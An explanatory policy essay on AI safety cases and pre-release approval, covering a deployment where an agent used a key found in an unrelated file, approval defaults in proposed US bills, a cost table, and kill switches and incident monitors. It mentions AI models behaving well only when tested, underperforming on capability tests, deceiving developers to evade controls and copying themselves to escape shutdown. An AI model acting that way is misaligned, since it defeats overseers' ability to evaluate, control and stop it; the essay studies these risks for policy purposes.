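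At PocketOS, the agent found a usable key in an unrelated file. A company preparing this safety case would have had to look for such keys before letting the agent start work. The proof about the gateway can't make up for an overlooked key. If there is a 1% chance that the company has missed one, that chance is still 1% even if the gateway is perfect.

The claim is much easier to support because the argument doesn't depend on how the model tends to behave. Suppose the company had no gateway and relied on 10,000 test sessions without an unauthorised deletion. Those tests wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 0.03% per session. An agent with that rate would have a 45% chance of at least one unauthorised deletion over 2,000 sessions in six months. To rule out a chance above 1%, the company would need about 600,000 clean tests.

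However, the gateway covers only deletion, so the agent might still fill the database with wrong values. The company would need a separate argument to rule that out.

In this example, the deployment matters as much as the model. The EU's code applies to models and not to the systems companies build from them, although it tells providers to consider the software a model will be part of, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A model's provider can't know which keys a customer has left in its files, so only the customer can complete a safety case like this one.

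### Approval before release

A regulator that approves models before release must decide what to do when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. It can refuse the model, which will keep out some safe ones, or approve it and give up soundness, the guarantee that every approved model is safe.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a press release on 3 December 2026 (carried by Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the verification. Because a model stays unreleased until it is approved, a verification result of "unknown" has the same effect as "reject" unless the approver accepts inconclusive evidence.

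OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint has the opposite default. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that it would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release, but would not let CAISI block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Such a default also gives developers little reason to make their models easy to evaluate, whereas requiring a verdict before release would give them a strong reason to help evaluators reach one.

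A draft bill from Anthropic would put the burden of showing danger on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. SB 53 uses almost the same thresholds to identify the risks that developers must plan for, whereas the draft uses them to limit what the government may block. If the evidence were inconclusive, the model would go ahead.

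Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic calls the proposals sensible. With a stated threshold, developers at least know what the government must show, which they can't learn from the existing review process. In August 2026, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced a letter in which five senators criticised the administration's "opaque standards" for judging the national security risk of new models. The review is voluntary, under an executive order. When the government clears a model without publishing its standards, outsiders can't tell whether evaluators found good evidence of safety or failed to find a problem.

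The review has already delayed one release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone but first gave it to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

A developer can choose a limited release instead of either withholding a model or releasing it to everyone. It then needs evidence only about how a few known users will behave. Another option is to release the model with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the protections it had designed for models that could. Both options still require someone to judge whether the restrictions are strong enough.

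### The cost of each mistake

The better default depends on how many models remain undecided and what each mistake costs. In an example with invented figures, an approver examines 100 models, 95 safe and five dangerous. The evaluators clear 60 of the safe models and find dangerous failures in three of the five unsafe ones. That leaves 37 undecided models, 35 safe and two dangerous, and the approver can't tell which are which. Rejecting a safe model costs $100 million in lost benefits.

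| | Refuse all 37 | Admit all 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models kept out | 35 | 0 |
| Dangerous models released | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost if each dangerous release does $1 billion of damage | $3.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Total cost if each dangerous release does $10 billion of damage | $3.5 billion | $20 billion |

The two policies cost the same if a dangerous release does $1.75 billion of damage. Above that figure, the approver should refuse.

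Better evaluations can change which policy is cheaper. If evaluators learn to clear 30 more of the safe models, only five safe and two dangerous ones remain undecided. Refusing all seven then costs $0.5 billion, so refusal is the cheaper policy even if each dangerous release does only $1 billion of damage. An approver can therefore refuse undecided models at a lower cost when evaluators can recognise more of the safe ones.

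In practice, an approver doesn't know what share of the undecided models is dangerous. That share may be higher than among models in general, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them is likely to end up undecided. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the damage from the worst harms either, and the calculation depends mostly on that number.

A developer loses revenue when the approver rejects a safe model, but other people suffer most of the harm when the approver accepts a dangerous one. The SAFE AI Act would shift some of the cost of that harm to developers by making them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

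### Certificates, monitors and judgement

Some of the wording in these proposals would be much easier to check than the rest.

| Requirement | Where it appears | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within limits on the inputs to AI development | SAFE AI Act draft | A certificate, such as a complete record of the computing power used |
| Be able to shut a system down | AI Kill Switch Act | A run-time mechanism, with regular drills |
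| Maintain "meaningful human oversight" | SAFE AI Act draft | Judgement |
| Keep systemic risks acceptable | EU code of practice | Judgement, based on tests and monitoring |
| Take due care | Senate draft | Judgement, often after the harm |

Hashim and colleagues describe a provision that would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. An auditor can check a limit on computing power by adding up the recorded use, but must also establish that the record is complete. This check doesn't require any prediction about the model, but it also doesn't show that the model is safe. A limit on the growth of capabilities is harder to check, because a model might do worse on tests than it could.

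According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act is meant to ensure that the largest developers can shut down a system that malfunctions, causes serious harm or escapes human control. If the rule sets a shutdown deadline of, say, 60 seconds, a single drill can reveal a failure to meet it. Developers can also cut the power without analysing the model. But this works only on computers they control, and an escaped system may have copied itself to others.

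Monitors and incident-reporting rules both need precisely defined events. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that much depends on the phrase "critical safety incident". It notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the incidents covered by that law still had no settled definition. Definitions of AI incidents already differ. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the California and New York laws count certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, does not. Someone has to judge whether a message was deceptive, even when a log proves that the model sent it.

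The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute, because criteria that suit current models may not suit later ones. The July version of the bill would instead give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks by public rulemaking. The official could then replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress, and developers could read the standard before they had to meet it.
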